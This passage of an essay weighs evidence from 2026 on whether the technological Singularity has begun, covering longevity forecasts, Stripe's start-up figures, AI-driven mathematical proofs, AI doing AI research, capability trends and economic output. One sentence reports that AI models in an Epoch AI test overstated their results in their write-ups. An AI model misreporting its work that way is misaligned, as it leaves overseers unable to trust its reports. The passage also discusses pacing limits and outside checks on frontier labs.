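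This trial also weakens the claim that tests of life extension must take a century. A treatment that halved death rates would be easy to detect. Among 2,000 American men aged 75, about 210 would normally die within three years, compared with about 110 on the treatment. No ageing drug has produced a result like that. Trials can't rule out a future treatment, but nobody has yet demonstrated even the first eight of the forty extra years.

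People who gain extra years must also be well enough to enjoy them. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that American men's life expectancy rose by 4.5 years between 1990 and 2016, but about a quarter of the gain was time in poor health. Women gained 2.4 years, a third of it in poor health. Austad's bet requires a sound mind at 150, which makes it much harder to win than a bet on survival alone.

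### Longevity on an AI timetable

Kurzweil's date of 2032 depends heavily on AI, which Ynetnews lists along with computational medicine and molecular biology. He told Science Friday that researchers would use simulated biology to work through "all kinds of diseases". His example was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, when scientists had previously worked out only about 170,000. This saved a great deal of laboratory work, but doctors can't predict from a protein's shape how taking a drug for ten years will affect an 80-year-old.

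Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, it would have only three years to invent treatments, test them and get them to patients by 2032. A new drug usually spends at least six years in human trials. Treatments that could bring about escape velocity by 2032 would therefore have to be in trials already, and none of those now in trials has shown an effect close to the required size. Simulations might eventually replace some trials, but regulators would first have to compare their predictions with real patients' outcomes.

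De Grey's dates are easier to examine because they depend mainly on biology, so a biologist can check his reasoning without having a view on AI. He shortened his estimate from 20 years to 18 because of growing evidence that different kinds of damage affect one another, so repairing one might reduce others. His dates may still be much too early, and when he gives a date a 50% chance, he considers it equally likely that the date will be missed.

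Some forecasts can already be checked. The mouse therapies de Grey predicted are overdue, and Kurzweil's prediction that technology would make him biologically 40 by 2024 failed. Olshansky's life expectancy ceiling of 85 years has held up well so far, although Hong Kong had reached it by 2019 and may soon exceed it. He based that forecast on death rates, without a theory of accelerating technology.

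The Singularity offers a reason why the trend might break, which the demographers' methods do not. But if escape velocity depends on human-level AI by 2029, it can't be more likely than that AI, and given the trials it should be much less likely. Kurzweil could be right about AI in 2029 and wrong about ageing in 2032, and someone who had treated the two as one forecast would not know which part to revise.

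## Measurements from 2026 set against the claim that the Singularity has begun

Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity is still six years away. But the company heads who declared in 2026 that the Singularity had begun were describing the present, so readers can compare their claim with that year's measurements. The result depends on which definition of the Singularity they meant.

### What each sense predicts

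If change is accelerating, progress should be faster than it used to be in many fields, not just one. That doesn't give the Singularity a starting date. On a smooth curve like Kurzweil's, 2026 continues the same trend as earlier years, so anyone who says the Singularity began in 2026 would need to show a break in the trend.

If an intelligence explosion is under way, AI progress should keep speeding up as AI does more of the research. A single jump in speed isn't enough to show this, because better AI should accelerate the research again and produce a second jump in less time than the first took.

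A prediction horizon, beyond which informed forecasts should do no better than uninformed ones, is harder to observe. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI since 2021, but they can correct for errors that consistently run in one direction. Beyond a real horizon, that correction wouldn't help. Nobody has said how bad forecasts would have to become to show that we had reached one.

The definition Clark gave the IMF requires AI to speed up science until people struggle to keep up. Evidence of this would be results arriving faster than specialists can absorb them.

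### Stripe dates the start to 1 January

The most precise date came from the payments company Stripe (2026), which told its investors on 19 August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Its leaders distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts and said they had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the number of new firms.

Stripe gave *Fortune* more detail. Kahn reported that since January, incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up a Delaware company, had more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe were up 50% on the year before, the biggest jump ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage.

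*Atlas Year* (Collison, 2025) reported that Atlas incorporations grew 36% in 2025, so the doubling in 2026 was a real acceleration. The revenue figure looks more like a continuing trend. SaaStr, a site for software founders, reported, from Stripe's annual letter, that new businesses in 2025 were already growing about 50% faster than those of 2024. The two revenue figures measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that new businesses were improving at a similar rate before the Singularity supposedly began.

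Atlas may also have taken customers from rivals. Collison put its share of new Delaware C corporations, the usual form for a start-up that wants investors, at over 20%. In the August letter, its share of all Delaware incorporations was over a quarter. If the two shares were comparable, Atlas's incorporations could double only if total Delaware incorporations rose by about 60% (2 × 20 / 25 = 1.6), and taking customers from rivals would not explain that rise. The calculation is rough because one share covers only C corporations and the other covers all incorporations.

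National figures rose much less. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data, which found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger companies stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents letting founders manage without staff. Foreign founders may explain part of the difference between Atlas and the national data, since Europe was already Atlas's fastest-growing region in 2025.

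Stripe's customers are also unusual. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* calls Stripe the payment partner of choice for much of Silicon Valley, and Stripe acknowledged that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Its customers include 88% of Forbes's list of 50 leading AI companies. Stripe would therefore see a boom in AI start-ups well before most of the economy did.

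Stripe also had a commercial reason to emphasize the change. In the same letter, it announced that it was buying OpenRouter, which directs requests to different AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the price at more than $8 billion. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* complained of woolly notions "stated with axiomatic certainty". That is a little unfair, because the word "decided" presents the date as a working assumption. Stripe's figures are good evidence that AI has made small companies easier to start, but that could happen without any of the three kinds of Singularity.

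### Mathematics

The strongest evidence for the claim comes from mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result the next day.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four.

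AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides another baseline. It estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, though it warns of biases in the data. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in half a year is

100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35

so the actual number was about ninety times as high. The same formula gives 21 solutions for the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's count.

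Most open problems are still unsolved. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the results that OpenAI released in October. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 major problems, and the model produced results on 372. Of these, it fully solved 63% (about 6% of the 4,000) and proved special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for exceptions. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated to cost between $100 and $1,000.

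Kahn reported that mathematicians would need months, perhaps years, to understand these proofs, so Clark's condition already holds in this one field.

The effects outside mathematics are much smaller so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he was sure some would follow once people understood the ideas. One result was a faster Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. If we take the exponent he quotes literally, the new algorithm would save less than one step in thirty billion on a billion data points.

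Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because computers can check proofs and the work doesn't require recruiting patients or building factories. Even a ninetyfold increase in mathematics is little evidence of how fast researchers can finish a drug trial.

### AI as an AI researcher

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine. The experiments run on computers, but they are expensive and often give noisy results.

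*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can improve AI. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper, which the models had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

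Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. This problem recurs in such tests because each new model may have read the answer to the previous one. A single method is also a small sample, but other tests suggest the same conclusion. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents worked on unpublished research questions and the original researchers rejected the resulting papers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that none of its research agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method.

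AI does much better at research that people have already defined. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of the smaller model's training from a fairly vague instruction. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. It also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened.

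Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to take the loop seriously anyway. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. For an earlier period, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that additional computing contributed more than algorithms did.

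If Kaplan is right, AI systems that do research could speed up the most important source of progress without waiting for new chip factories. But human researchers also invent algorithms, and he doesn't show how much of the recent progress came from AI. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it still limits experiments.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence that the loop has started, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

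### Whether AI progress sped up in 2026

AI progress did accelerate, but most clearly two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves, including a hyperbolic Singularity curve, to four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for earlier models.

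That result suggests a single change of speed rather than continuous acceleration. It isn't decisive, because several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

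In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at OpenAI and Anthropic separately. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for the second change, but nobody credited them for the first, when agents were much weaker. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training of reasoning models later. An intelligence explosion would become more plausible if either company's rate of improvement doubled again.

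OpenAI's newest data may show such a change. The measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(average of ln p)

A language model's pretraining loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the acceleration remarkable.

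gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that came out around March as two years of research arriving at once. A company that catches up on delayed work will show a steep improvement even if its researchers are no faster than before. The next few models should help to distinguish the explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in loss should slow again once it has used up the backlog, whereas a feedback loop should make it steeper.

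Loss also covers only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trying tasks. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the capability indexes. METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

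The length of tasks that AI can complete has become a less useful measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. A planner can conclude that the tasks are getting longer, but the measurements are too imprecise to show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking.

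### The wider economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment because companies spend most of the money on imports. If a company buys a $100 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $100 import, so output doesn't change.

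In its annual letter, Stripe attributes half of GDP growth to demand for computing, according to a SaaStr headline. The two estimates could both be right if the larger one does not subtract imports.

Furman put the total gain at about 0.6% once he included the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. That is roughly $180 billion in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. But both effects come from people spending money because they expect AI to be valuable, and they would occur even if AI turned out not to be valuable. Productivity, the amount people produce per hour, is the better test. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

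These figures count against an economic Singularity in 2026 but not against a later one, because businesses used computers for decades before productivity rose. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that AI researchers, who have the best access to the tools, had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

### The senses and the measures

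In the table, "undefined" means that the sense doesn't specify what reading would count for or against it.

| Sense of Singularity | Open problems in mathematics | AI inventing AI methods | Trend in AI capabilities | Economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Met | Undefined | Met, since 2024 | Not met |
| Prediction horizon | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Intelligence explosion | Undefined | Not met | Not met | Undefined |
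| Clark's definition | Met | Not met | Undefined | Undefined |

"Not met" means only that the evidence hasn't appeared yet. An explosion that has just begun is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, so the two entries for an explosion could change within a year or two.

### How experts reach opposite verdicts

van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports that two South African experts agreed on the test but not on the verdict. This can easily happen when a test leaves its threshold open.

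One test is whether AI has surpassed human intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) quotes Yaniv Romano of the Technion, an Israeli university, who thought the Singularity might have arrived because AI could solve mathematical problems that people couldn't. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepted that AI was very good at mathematical proofs but said that the Singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". More proofs would strengthen Romano's case but not Seth's, which depends on what AI does worst.

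Testing Seth's version requires a measure of what AI does badly, and those measurements are unstable too. On ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar skills, the top model scored 30.2% in July, while people usually score close to 100%. But MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the test's public questions rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when a different setup let it keep its private reasoning. Two experts who agreed to judge AI by its worst subject could still disagree about which setup to use.

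The same problem affects tests of self-improvement. If people make 5% of the decisions about research direction, one expert may say that AI does nearly all the work, while another may answer that the 5% determines what the rest of the work is for. Axios noted in August that people still selected the research goals. The experts could settle the disagreement only by agreeing beforehand on a measurable result, such as how much progress slowed when people stopped choosing the goals.

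### What the word adds

Hearing that the Singularity has begun tells someone who already knows all the measurements nothing new. It could help someone who knows only some of them to infer the rest if the measurements rose together, but in 2026 they didn't. The main capability index accelerated in 2024, Stripe's sign-ups jumped in January 2026, the wave of mathematical results came in the second half of 2026, and productivity has barely moved. Someone who heard only that the Singularity had begun might well guess that the economy was booming because of what AI could do.

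The best case for the word "Singularity" is that it expresses a belief that better AI speeds up research, research produces better technology, and technology raises output. On this view, the economic gains are coming. That is a forecast, but nobody can score it without a date and a size for the gains, and Stripe gave neither. Stripe also said that nobody can know specifically how AI will reshape the world.

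People who want to slow AI down have mostly proposed limits on particular measurements. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them better. Even a limit this precise has loopholes. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model could never use the letter Z. It would give that letter a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and the model would stay within the limit.

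In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing a more direct measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. The paper also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. If several companies published the share of research done by AI each year and outside evaluators checked it, forecasters could test for an intelligence explosion without having to agree on whether the Singularity had begun.
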